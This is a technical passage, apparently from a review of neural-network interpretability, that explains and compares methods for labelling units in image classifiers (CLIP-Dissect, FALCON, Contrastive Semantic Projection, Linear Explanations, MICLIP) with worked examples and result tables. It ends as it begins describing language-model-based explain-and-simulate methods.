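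In an invented example of the effect of soft membership, a unit responds strongly to two photographs of dogs on a lawn and weakly to one of an empty lawn. The remaining probability in each image goes to other words.

| Image | Membership | *p*("dog") | Soft factor | *p*("grass") | Soft factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Another dog on a lawn | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
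| Empty lawn | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Product | | 0.006 | 0.309 | 0.108 | 0.189 |

If all three images count as full exemplars, "grass" scores much higher than "dog" (0.108 against 0.006), because the empty lawn almost rules out "dog". With soft membership, the empty lawn has little influence and "dog" scores higher (0.309 against 0.189).

Calculating the penalty requires at least one more unit. Suppose the layer has a second unit with memberships of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for the same three images, so that it responds most to the empty lawn. Its products are 0.065 for "dog" and 0.407 for "grass", so the layer's averages are 0.187 and 0.298. With *λ* = 1, the first unit's scores are log(0.309/0.187) = 0.50 for "dog" and log(0.189/0.298) = −0.46 for "grass". The second unit scores −1.05 for "dog" and 0.31 for "grass", so the two units get different labels.

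In their experiments, Oikarinen and Weng gave a unit's top image a membership of 0.998, lowered the value in equal steps to 0.97 for the hundredth image, and set it to 0 for the rest. They used *a* = 10 and *λ* = 1. The small difference between 0.998 and 0.97 has a large effect when the word list is long. With 20,000 words, the average probability is 0.00005. A word whose CLIP product with an image is 0.2 above the usual level gets about *e*<sup>2</sup>, or 7.4, times as much, which is only 0.00037. The soft factor cannot fall below 1 − *m<sub>i</sub>*, which is 0.002 for the first image and 0.03 for the hundredth, so one mismatched image cannot rule a word out. Because of this minimum, the better word's factor is about 16% higher than an average word's for the first image but only 1% higher for the hundredth, so the top image counts roughly 15 times as much.

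### How much the choice of function matters

Oikarinen and Weng compared the four functions on the output layer of a classifier, which has one unit per class, so the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. They used each function to label the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the 1,000 class names as the concept set, and measured the share of exact matches, which would be 0.1% by guessing.

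| Probing set | Cosine | Rank reorder | Weighted PMI | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 36.3% | 23.8% | 46.2% |
| Broden | 5.7% | 57.5% | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation | 15.9% | 89.8% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 11.4% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 95.4% |
| Average | 10.4% | 68.4% | 61.2% | 76.8% |

The networks, images and CLIP products are the same in every column, so the gap between 10.4% and 76.8% is due to the comparison rule alone. SoftWPMI's lead is largest on the two probing sets that differ most from the network's training images, where a unit has fewer good exemplars. When SoftWPMI picks the wrong name, the correct one often ranks close behind. In a run recorded with Oikarinen and Weng's code, the correct class was among the five best-scoring names for 90% of the units when the probing images came from Broden.

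The 95% figure was measured under very favourable conditions. The correct answer is always on the list, the probing images show the classes the network learned, and output units have a clearer meaning than most hidden ones. Oikarinen and Weng also tuned weighted PMI on this same layer, and they do not mention using a separate set of units to tune SoftWPMI.

They repeated the comparison with the 20,000 common words in place of the class names. Many class names consist of several words and cannot be on such a list, so they scored each label by its similarity to the class name, using the cosine similarity between vectors from the language model mpnet. The average score was .258 when labels were chosen by cosine similarity, .426 with rank reorder, .448 with weighted PMI and .453 with SoftWPMI. With ImageNet validation images, weighted PMI was slightly ahead of SoftWPMI (.530 against .526). For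 labelling units with common words, avoiding plain cosine similarity therefore matters much more than choosing between the two versions of PMI.

Later work from the same laboratory complicates this ranking. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores that measure how well a concept fits a unit. In one check, they took a unit's correct concept and marked random extra images as showing it until the concept covered twice as many images, which should lower a sound score. Cosine similarity fell for 99% of units and weighted PMI for only 59%, although weighted PMI passed with some settings.

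The two studies applied cosine similarity to different kinds of data. In the 2025 check, each image either showed the concept or did not, so a concept had a value of zero on most images. CLIP's products instead give a word some score on every image, and thousands of small differences on irrelevant images can outweigh the large ones on the exemplars. Cosine similarity may therefore be a reasonable way to judge a label against reliable annotations but a poor way to find one with CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng's code also contains a variant that subtracts the average from each vector and cubes the values, which gives more weight to strong activations, but the published comparison omits it.

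### Choosing the words and the images

This table shows how the labels for the same output units also depend on the two collections the user supplies. Higher values mean the labels were closer to the class names, again measured with mpnet. All rows use SoftWPMI.

| Probing set | Concept set | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Broden's concepts | .420 |
| ImageNet validation | 3,000 common words | .416 |
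| ImageNet validation | 10,000 common words | .470 |
| ImageNet validation | 20,000 common words | .526 |
| ImageNet validation | ImageNet class names | .975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | .366 |
| Broden | 20,000 common words | .395 |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 20,000 common words | .523 |

A longer list of common words helps, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 words helps as much as going from 3,000 to 10,000. Broden's list of concepts is less than half as long as the list of 3,000 common words but does as well, presumably because every concept names something that can appear in a picture. The class names do far better than any general list, but they contain the exact answers, which nobody has for a hidden unit.

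The sensible starting point is therefore a long general list plus the vocabulary of the network's subject, which can be added as extra lines in a text file. The list can also include phrases, which can settle ambiguities. For example, the class names in Oikarinen and Weng's files include both "crane, bird" and "crane, machine". They also tried building two-word labels automatically by joining pairs of the 100 best single words for a unit. They considered the first results promising, but the search was slow and the labels were inconsistent.

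The probing images should resemble the ones the network was trained on. Replacing ImageNet photographs with CIFAR-100, which has tiny photographs in 100 classes, lowers the similarity from .526 to .366, a larger drop than from cutting the word list to 3,000 words. Adding Broden to the ImageNet photographs makes almost no difference for output units. It may still help with early layers, since Broden includes close-up photographs of textures, but the ablation covers only the output layer.

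A unit's label can change with the sample of probing images, even when the probing set is well chosen. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers resampled the probing images 100 times and labelled units of a ResNet-50 each time. CLIP-Dissect produced more varied and more abstract concepts than network dissection, but its labels were less stable. The researchers suggest that network dissection is more stable because it uses information about where in the image a unit fires.

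### Running time

CLIP-Dissect is fast enough to make such repeats practical. Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on five layers of a ResNet-50, using the same graphics card.

| Method | Time for five layers |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| MILAN | 55 minutes 30 seconds |
| Network dissection | More than 4 hours |
| Compositional explanations | Well over 14 hours |

These times cover only the labelling, not the annotation and training that the other methods needed beforehand. An early version of CLIP-Dissect was slower. Oikarinen and Weng reported in their 2022 workshop paper that it took tens of minutes to label one layer of a large network.

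The method saves time by running each image through CLIP and the network only once, and each word through the text encoder only once. After that, labelling consists of looking up rows of *P*. SoftWPMI needs only 100 rows for each unit, since all the other images have a membership of zero. According to a log saved with Oikarinen and Weng's code, scoring 2,048 units against 20,000 words took 14 seconds. The code also saves the CLIP vectors and the activations, so a user who changes the word list has to compute only the new word vectors and the scores.

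### Naming a concept that the probing set lacks

CLIP-Dissect can label a unit with a concept that appears in none of the probing images, which network dissection cannot do because the concept's IoU would be zero. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of the ImageNet ResNet-50 using CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, as the probing set. The method still gave the correct breed to 46 of the 118 dog units (39%) and the correct species to 22 of the 59 bird units (37%). A random guess among the 118 dog breeds would be right less than 1% of the time. The candidate labels were presumably the 1,000 class names, since one of the published examples, "little blue heron", could not come from a list of single words.

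The units for the little blue heron and the great white heron got their names from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Among the CIFAR-100 images, these were the most similar to a heron for the network, perhaps because of their colours, outlines or surroundings. CLIP also places such images slightly closer to the heron's name than to most other names, and SoftWPMI detects this small difference when it is larger for one unit than for the rest of the layer.

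CLIP's own associations cannot fully explain the labels, because CLIP processes the same images and names for every unit and only the activations differ. If the activations carried no information about the breed, the method could not get 46 of the labels right. Visual similarity in the network must match visual similarity in CLIP to some extent, even for things that are missing from the images.

However, the experiment does not justify trusting such a label on a hidden unit. A unit that responded to grey shapes against blue water would also be active on dolphins, and could get the same heron label. The output layer is known to contain a heron unit, but nobody knows whether a hidden unit responds to herons or to what dolphins and herons have in common. Oikarinen and Weng report how often dog units got the right breed, but not how often other units were wrongly labeled as dogs. Even among the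 dog units, 61% got a wrong name, and nothing in the method's output distinguishes them from the correctly named ones.

The dog result is a little less surprising because CIFAR-100 has wolves and foxes, though no dogs. A helper function in Oikarinen and Weng's code counts ImageNet's wolves and foxes among the classes with relatives in CIFAR-100, and some dog breeds, such as the Siberian husky, look much like wolves. The bird result is stronger evidence because CIFAR-100 has nothing as close to a bird, yet the success rate was almost the same as for dogs.

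A label for something absent from the probing set is best treated as a guess, and it is easy to check. If CLIP-Dissect labels a hidden unit "heron" based on images of dolphins, the user can collect photographs of herons and see whether they activate the unit more than the dolphin images did.

### Where the labels go wrong

Most of the failures Oikarinen and Weng describe are in early layers, where units respond to simple patterns. They compared labels for units in the first layers of a ResNet-152 with what the images show.

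| What the unit appears to detect | CLIP-Dissect's label |
|---|---|
| Blue | "underwater" |
| Stripes | "zebra" |
| White backgrounds | A label that misses the background entirely |
| Nothing that people could identify | "music" |

In the first two cases, the label names an object or scene that often appears with the pattern. Underwater photographs are mostly blue, and zebras are the most obviously striped things in many photo collections. The human annotators made the same mistake with the blue unit. On a ResNet-50, several units that MILAN described as responding to blue or green objects were labeled "snorkeling".

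The word list also contains "stripes", which CLIP-Dissect assigned to other early units, so a gap in the list doesn't explain the label "zebra". A more likely cause is that CLIP compares a word with the whole picture. If the most striped pictures in the probing set all show zebras, "zebra" matches them at least as well as "stripes" does. The penalty may add to the problem in an early layer, where many units respond to stripes, because it lowers a word's score more when the word matches many units.

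The white-background unit shows another consequence of using one vector per image. Its exemplars can contain any object, as long as there is nothing behind it. CLIP tends to match text to the main subject of a picture, so the blank background that the exemplars share barely affects the products. An activation map would show that the unit fires around the objects, but the averaging step removes this information.

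CLIP-Dissect has some success with early layers. It correctly named several colour units and labelled one unit as responding to text, which MILAN had missed. The text label is more impressive because the writing filled only part of each picture and CLIP-Dissect had no record of where in the picture the unit was active.

Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may also fail on networks that need highly specific knowledge, such as classifiers of astronomical images. A longer word list will not help if CLIP cannot tell two kinds of galaxy apart. They propose replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the field. The rest of the procedure stays the same, but training such a model requires enough paired images and text from the field. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) takes this approach for breast X-rays, with a concept set made for mammography. It compares networks with different training and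 finds that some clinically important features remain underrepresented.

### Deciding when to reject a label

CLIP-Dissect labels every unit, including ones like the "music" unit, because some word always has the highest score. To filter out the worst labels, Oikarinen and Weng set a minimum SoftWPMI score. Two people rated the labels of 500 randomly chosen units against each unit's ten top images, giving 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a poor one. The ratings averaged 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng then chose the lowest cutoff that gave the units above it an average rating of at least 0.75, which was a SoftWPMI score of 0.16. Units at or below it averaged 0.53.

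With *λ* = 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's expected probability for this unit and its average over the layer. Since *e*<sup>0.16</sup> is about 1.17, a unit passes the 0.16 cutoff if its best word is at least about 17% more probable for it than for the average unit. This is a weak requirement in absolute terms, and it depends on the word list, the probing set, the scaling factor and the other units in the layer. For instance, with 1,000 words instead of 20,000, each word has a higher probability on average and the scores spread out more. A user who changes any of these needs a new cutoff, and therefore new human judgments.

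By this standard, 69.7% of the units in a ResNet-18 scene classifier and 77.8% of those in the ImageNet ResNet-50 are interpretable. The cutoff is not enough to support Oikarinen and Weng's conclusion that around 20–30% of units have no simple explanation. A unit can also score poorly because the right word is not on the list, because the probing set has too few suitable images, or because CLIP does not detect the feature, as with white backgrounds. The average of 0.53 below the cutoff also means that many of the rejected labels were at least partly right. The score is still a practical way for a user with thousands of labels to decide which ones to check first.

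## Accounting for location, contrast and weaker activations

CLIP-Dissect matches words to whole images, so it can miss a unit that responds to the background. It is also poor at separating a unit's concept from whatever tends to appear alongside it, and its best scoring rule uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most. Several later methods address these problems, but they usually need more computation or produce a longer description.

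### Cropping images and discarding shared words

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON, a five-step method for describing a unit with a handful of words, in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. They applied it mainly to the final layer of self-supervised networks, which learn from images without class labels.

1. Collect the probing images on which the unit's activation exceeds a high threshold.
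2. Crop each image to the part that drives the activation, using a heatmap from GradCAM, a method that traces a value back through the network with gradients.
3. Use CLIP to find the five captions that best match each crop. The captions come from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the internet.
4. Take the nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from these captions, drop generic words such as "photo", and score the rest.
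5. Find images that resemble the exemplars but barely activate the unit. Extract words from them in the same way, and delete those words from the list.

The score in step 4 rewards words that appear in good captions for many of the crops. If *C<sub>q,p</sub>* is the cosine similarity between crop *q* and its caption *p*, the score of a word *w* over the set *T* of crops is

$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q\in T}\;\max_{p\,\ni\,w}\,C_{q,p}$$

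A crop counts as 0 if none of its captions contains the word. Suppose "shaggy" appears in captions for two of three crops, with best similarities of 0.36 and 0.33. Its score is (0.36 + 0.33 + 0)/3 = 0.23, above the cutoff of 0.08.

In step 5, FALCON measures similarity between images using the network's own activations. An image qualifies if the unit's activation is below its average but the rest of the layer responds much as it does to the exemplars (a dot product of at least 0.7 with their mean). Such images should share everything with the exemplars except the unit's concept.

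One unit in SimCLR, a self-supervised network, responds to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). FALCON deleted "white" and "dog" because similar images with low activation also produced them. The remaining four words are more specific, but a reader who has never heard of a komondor might now think "coat" means a garment. Although "dog" does not distinguish this unit from similar ones, it is true of the unit and helps a reader understand the other words.

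In a test on 115 units, crowd workers chose FALCON's words as the best explanation 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and network dissection's 0.1%. The task favoured FALCON, though. Workers saw the exemplars next to similar images with low activation and had to pick the words that fit only the exemplars, and only FALCON had used the low-activation images to choose its words.

FALCON also leaves most units without a description. Kalibhat and colleagues required more than ten images above the activation threshold, which only about 20% of units had, and some of those units still showed no visible theme. This share depends on the threshold, so the other 80% are not necessarily meaningless. The researchers addressed this by describing groups of units that are active together. In DINO, for instance, one unit responded to both mushrooms and underwater coral. Images that activated both this unit and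 a second one showed only morel mushrooms, while images that activated it and a third showed only coral reefs.

FALCON needs no training, and LAION's captions come with CLIP vectors, but the user has to search an enormous caption collection and set several thresholds for each network. This is worth doing for a few late-layer units whose exemplars all show the same kind of object, when the user wants to know what distinguishes those exemplars from similar images.

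### Subtracting the contrast instead of deleting words

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, argue that deleting words outright is brittle because a word can be partly relevant. They also wanted a method that works for any single unit. From the probing images that activate the unit less than its average, they pair each exemplar with the one most similar to it, as measured by CLIP, and use these pairs in two ways.

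One use is to generate candidate labels. A vision-language model, which generates text from images and text, receives a grid of nine exemplars and a grid of their nine counterparts. It is prompted to name three concepts that all the exemplars share and the counterparts lack. For 200 units, 529 of the 600 labels were different, compared with 390 when the model received only the exemplars.

The other use is to choose among candidates. Contrastive semantic projection (CSP) subtracts from each exemplar's CLIP vector the part that it shares with its counterpart. If *φ<sup>+</sup>* is the exemplar's vector and *φ<sup>−</sup>* the counterpart's, both of length one, the result is

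$$v=\phi^{+}-\gamma\,(\phi^{+}\!\cdot\phi^{-})\,\phi^{-}$$

where *γ* runs from 0 (no subtraction) to 1 (full subtraction). CSP adds up these vectors over all pairs, giving more weight to exemplars with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector has the largest dot product with the sum.

For example, a unit might respond to cartons, but its exemplars often show cats sitting in them. In a space with one axis for "carton" and one for "cat", the exemplar's vector might be (0.6, 0.8), and the vector for its counterpart, a cat without a carton, would be (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.8, so *v* = (0.6, 0.8 − 0.8*γ*).

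| | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.25 | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "carton" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "cat" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Without subtraction, "cat" scores highest, and above *γ* = 0.25, "carton" does. Real concepts are not at right angles in CLIP's space, so subtracting one also removes some of the other. Bouanani and colleagues show one case where subtraction helps and one where it removes too much. For a unit whose exemplars nearly all contained spiders, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP chose "spider web", which activated the unit much more strongly. For an elephant unit, whose counterparts showed other animals in the same habitat, full subtraction removed so much of the animal content that CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant. With *γ* = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

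The team tested each label by generating images from it and measuring the unit's average activation on them, as a percentage of its maximum on the probing images. They tested 200 units from each of two classifiers and two sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. The candidate labels were ImageNet-21k class names, either alone or with those the vision-language model had written from both grids.

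| Units from | CLIP-Dissect, class names | CSP, class names | CLIP-Dissect, added labels | CSP, added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 41.7 |
| Autoencoder, top-*k* version | 53.2 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| Autoencoder, standard version | 33.4 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 35.3 |

These figures use *γ* = 1. CSP is ahead in every row, but its lead is only 0.9 to 4.2 points, with standard errors of roughly 1.5 to 2 points. The gain over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant when all units are pooled. In three of the four rows, adding labels helped CLIP-Dissect more than switching to CSP did. Much of that benefit comes from simply having more labels. On ResNet-50, labels written from the exemplars alone had already raised CLIP-Dissect to 36.4. A user with a working CLIP-Dissect setup would therefore probably do better to improve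 the candidate list before changing the scoring rule.

### Contrastive labels for skin-lesion images

Contrast should be most useful where all the images look alike. Bouanani and colleagues tested this on 64 sparse-autoencoder features from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The probing images came from ISIC 2019, a set of about 25,000 close-up photographs of benign and malignant lesions. Each feature had 16 exemplars and 16 counterparts. The initial candidates were the dataset's eight diagnoses, and GPT-5.2 wrote more.

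No suitable image generator was available, so the team scored each label on held-out images. A separate dermatology model estimated how well the label fit each image, and the score is 100 times the correlation between these estimates and the feature's activations.

| Method | Diagnoses only | Plus labels from exemplars | Plus labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
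| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| CSP, *γ* = 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| CSP, *γ* = 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

CSP extends SemanticLens, which averages the exemplars' vectors without subtracting anything. Full subtraction did badly because the exemplars and their counterparts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96. Subtracting vectors that similar leaves one only 0.28 times as long as the original, and much of it may be noise. CSP with *γ* = 0.5 has the best score in the table, but it leads CLIP-Dissect by 2.4 points and each score has a standard error of about 2.2. With only 64 features, the ranking of these two methods is uncertain. CSP's improvement from better candidates is clearer, though its starting point, with eight diagnoses as the candidates, was very low.

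The individual labels are perhaps more persuasive. Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. That label could not explain the activation, because the counterparts were the same kind of photograph. CSP labelled the feature "longitudinal nail streaks". No dermatologist judged the labels, and the experiment did not test whether they help anyone detect melanoma.

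CSP uses pretrained models and needs no further training. The only added computation is one similarity search per exemplar. It suits units whose exemplars share an obvious distraction, provided that the probing set contains similar images without the unit's concept. The right *γ* varies between datasets, and CSP includes no principled way to choose it.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images

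FALCON and CSP still build a description from the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network such images account for. They set the units of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how accuracy and loss (the training error measure) changed on each ImageNet validation image. They defined a unit's impact on an image as the average of the two changes, each taken as a share of the network's total. They then added up the absolute impacts, starting with the image that activated the unit most.

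| Images, from highest activation down | Share of the unit's total impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%), as in MILAN | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%), as in CLIP-Dissect | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 15 matters about nine times as much as an average image, so these images are a reasonable place to start, but there are very few of them. Because the measure uses absolute values, thousands of tiny changes can also add up to more than a few large ones, and some of those changes may not follow any pattern that could be described. The result shows that a label for the top images leaves most of the effect unexplained, but even a better label might not explain all of it.

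Unit 136 in the network's last block, for example, activates most strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Methods that rely on the top images miss the animals.

### Describing a unit as a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng's alternative, Linear Explanations, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. To predict the unit's activation on an image, the method multiplies each weight by the probability that the image shows that concept and adds the results.

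Fitting the weights requires a table of these probabilities for every probing image and candidate concept. One version of the method fills the table from the dataset's class labels, adding broader categories such as "mammal" from WordNet, a database of word relations. The other version uses pseudo-labels from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that judges each image–text pair separately, so it can give both "dog" and "grass" a high probability for the same photograph. For an image vector *I* and a text vector *T*, the probability is

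$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(I\cdot T+b)}}$$

Oikarinen and Weng set *a* and *b* so that the probabilities best match ImageNet's labels. They then fit the weights in two stages.

1. Fit a regression that predicts the unit's activation from all the concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
2. Build a short description from the result. Try the ten concepts with the highest weights, keep the one that most improves the prediction, and repeat. Stop at ten concepts, or when no further concept raises the correlation on a separate set of images by at least 0.02. At each step, refit the weights using only the chosen concepts.

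The fit covers all activations, so the description can include a concept that matters only at moderate activation levels, such as dogs for unit 136.

### The simulation test

A correct description of a unit should predict its activations on new images. Oikarinen and Weng adapted this idea, called simulation, from work on language models. They used a larger SigLIP model as the simulator, partly because using the same model to produce and test the descriptions could hide that model's errors.

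Suppose the description is 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and the simulator gives each animal a probability of 0.9 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.

| New image | Predicted activation | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Cat | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Dog and cat | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0.5 |

The two columns of this invented example have a correlation of 0.94. The description "dog" alone would predict 0.9 for the first and third images and 0 for the others, giving a correlation of 0.60. Correlation ignores scale, so a one-word label can be tested by giving it a weight of 1.

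Actual scores are much lower. The table shows average correlations for units near the end of five networks.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, class labels | Linear, SigLIP | Concepts per unit (SigLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | .187 | .292 | .377 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | .221 | .339 | .437 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | .230 | .433 | .497 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | .172 | .324 | .349 | 1.8 |
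| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | .055 | .188 | .218 | 1.5 |

On the ResNet-50, network dissection scored .124 and MILAN .092. The SigLIP version roughly doubled CLIP-Dissect's score on most of the networks, but a correlation of .377 means the description accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation.

The comparison somewhat favors the SigLIP version, since it and the simulator belong to the same family of models. With a CLIP model as the simulator, the SigLIP version's score on the ResNet-50 fell from .377 to .296, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from .187 to .173. The shared family therefore explains part of the lead, but not most of it. The test also covers all activations, whereas the older methods aim to describe only the top ones.

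A stricter version of the test replaces the unit's real activations in the network with the predicted ones. The score is 1 if the loss on every image stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than using the unit's average activation everywhere. On the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored .022 and the SigLIP version .073, both only slightly better than using the average.

Bouanani and colleagues later compared Linear Explanations with CSP, using both to label the same units with class names. Linear Explanations had the higher average correlation with activations across the four sets of units (27.6 against 24.2, times 100), while CSP's labels produced stronger activations on generated images for every set. These results would be expected if Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations and CSP fits the highest ones. On the skin-lesion features, Linear Explanations reached only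 18.5 even with the best candidates, which the team attributed to its settings and to the small number of images that activated each feature.

The method takes about 4 seconds per unit on one graphics card, plus a single 30-minute run of SigLIP on the probing images. For a layer of 2,048 units, the per-unit work takes a little over two hours, while CLIP-Dissect scores that many in seconds. Like CLIP-Dissect, the method ignores where in an image a unit activates, and on the first block of the ResNet-50 the SigLIP version scores only .231. Oikarinen and Weng suggest using pixel-level labels there, possibly from an open-vocabulary segmentation model, though this would take more computation.

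### When a longer description is worth reading

Longer descriptions account for only part of the extra accuracy. On ViT-B/16, the SigLIP version uses fewer than two concepts per unit and still scores twice as high as CLIP-Dissect. On the ResNet-50, taking the four concepts with the highest weights gives a correlation of .355, and taking five gives .377. Raising the stopping threshold above 0.02 would shorten the descriptions further but lose some accuracy.

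A list of weights can also obscure a pattern that a phrase would make obvious. For one randomly chosen unit, the SigLIP version produced 5.03 × ocarina + 2.77 × birdhouse + 2.28 × rodent + 1.98 × harmonica. MILAN labeled the unit "Animals and things with black dots". Ocarinas, birdhouses and harmonicas all have small dark holes, so MILAN's vague phrase may be closer to what the unit detects. A reader can apply the phrase to a new object, such as a colander, but would have to notice the holes before the weighted list was any help.

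Unit 136 shows the opposite risk, because someone who knew it only as a snow unit and switched it off would also change how the network responds to dogs. The sensible compromise is to search a layer with short labels and then fit a weighted sum for the few units someone plans to edit or rely on. A reader can usually start with the two or three largest weights, though software can use them all.

### Labels that take the output into account

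A weighted sum still describes only the images that activate a unit. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that a larger activation means the unit's concept is more strongly present. A negative activation can also push a network towards a class. A label based on the image can also mislead when the network misclassifies the image. If a network classifies a sea anemone as a feather boa, the image alone does not show which units led to the mistake.

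MICLIP therefore learns a direction in CLIP's space for each unit. Shi and colleagues ran 100,000 ImageNet images through the network and recorded all of a layer's activations for each image. They trained a linear map to turn these activations into a single CLIP-style vector. Training pulls this vector towards CLIP's image vector for the same image and CLIP's text vector for the class the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was right. It also pushes the vector away from the CLIP vectors for other images and predictions in the batch.

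Because the map is linear, the vector for an image is a sum of one fixed vector per unit, each multiplied by that unit's activation:

$$E(a)=\sum_i a_i\,E(e_i)$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of unit *i*, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is a list of zeros with a 1 in position *i*. The unit's label is the concept whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to *E(e<sub>i</sub>)*. This method doesn't require selecting exemplars, and a negative activation reverses the unit's contribution.

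On the output layer of a ResNet-50, MICLIP named all 1,000 classes correctly, compared with 95.6% for CLIP-Dissect. This is weak evidence for hidden units, because its training used the network's predicted classes, and the predicted class is the output unit with the highest value. Shi and colleagues also ran a more informative test on hidden units. For each ImageNet class, they picked the five hidden units that matched it best and either doubled their activations or set them to zero. If the units were well chosen, doubling should raise accuracy and zeroing should lower it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each intervention.

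| Units | Chosen by average activation | CLIP-Dissect | MICLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +2.3 / −9.0 | +3.1 / −12.3 | +5.3 / −17.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.2 / −1.4 | +0.2 / 0.0 | +0.2 / 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, autoencoder features | +4.3 / −12.0 | +2.3 / −7.3 | +3.9 / −11.0 |
| ViT-B/16, autoencoder features | +3.7 / −22.8 | +5.0 / −27.8 | +5.6 / −32.0 |

MICLIP clearly does best on the ResNet-50's own units. On autoencoder features from the same network, picking those with the highest average activation for the class works slightly better, so the size of an activation is more informative than the objection suggests. On the transformer's units, neither MICLIP nor CLIP-Dissect has much effect. Shi and colleagues took these units from the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Oikarinen and Weng had found that individual units there are much harder to describe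 than those inside the blocks, so autoencoder features are probably the better target.

The predicted classes account for most of the gain on the ResNet-50. Training the map on predictions alone gave changes of +5.7 and −18.0, slightly better than training it on both predictions and images. Training on images alone gave +3.7 and −12.6, close to CLIP-Dissect. But on a set of texture photographs with unfamiliar categories, doubling the units chosen by the predictions-only version lowered CLIP's accuracy by 2.6 points, while doubling those chosen by the full version raised it by 0.4. The images seem to help the map generalise beyond the classes it was trained on.

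Training on predictions finds activations that accompany a prediction, but only the interventions test whether those activations contribute to it. The interventions measure performance on the target concept, so a unit that made the network favour a class on every image could also score well.

In the team's tests, training took 30 minutes and labelling took 2 minutes, about the same as CLIP-Dissect on 100,000 images. MICLIP is a good choice for finding which units in a classifier affect a known class. Each new layer needs its own map, so CLIP-Dissect is simpler for a quick survey of many layers.

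## Having a language model write and test the description

A general-purpose language model can describe units without learning from people's descriptions of them, as MILAN's captioner had to, and without being given a list of words to choose from, as CLIP-Dissect must be. Researchers can show the model a unit's exemplars and ask what they have in common. They can also test a description before anyone relies on it, by having the model work out from the description which inputs should activate the unit. The best-known early version of this method described the units of a language model, and several vision versions came later.

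### Explain, simulate and score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe every unit in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. GPT-2 XL processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each unit has one activation per token. The lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) divide the procedure into three steps.

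1. Explain. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and take the 20 that activate the unit most. Show these to GPT-4 with the activation of every token, and ask for a short description of what the unit fires on.
2. Simulate. Give a second copy of GPT-4 the description and a text, but no activations. Have it predict the unit's activation on each token.
3. Score. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

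An example from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, illustrates how the score behaves. A unit fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activation is 10 in those cases and 0 otherwise, and the test text is "We won't stop at the bus stop so don't stop", with one token per word.

| Description | Predicted to fire on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Words 3 and 10 | 1.00 |
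| "stop" | Words 3, 7 and 10 | 0.76 |
| "stop" after "don't" | Word 10 | 0.67 |

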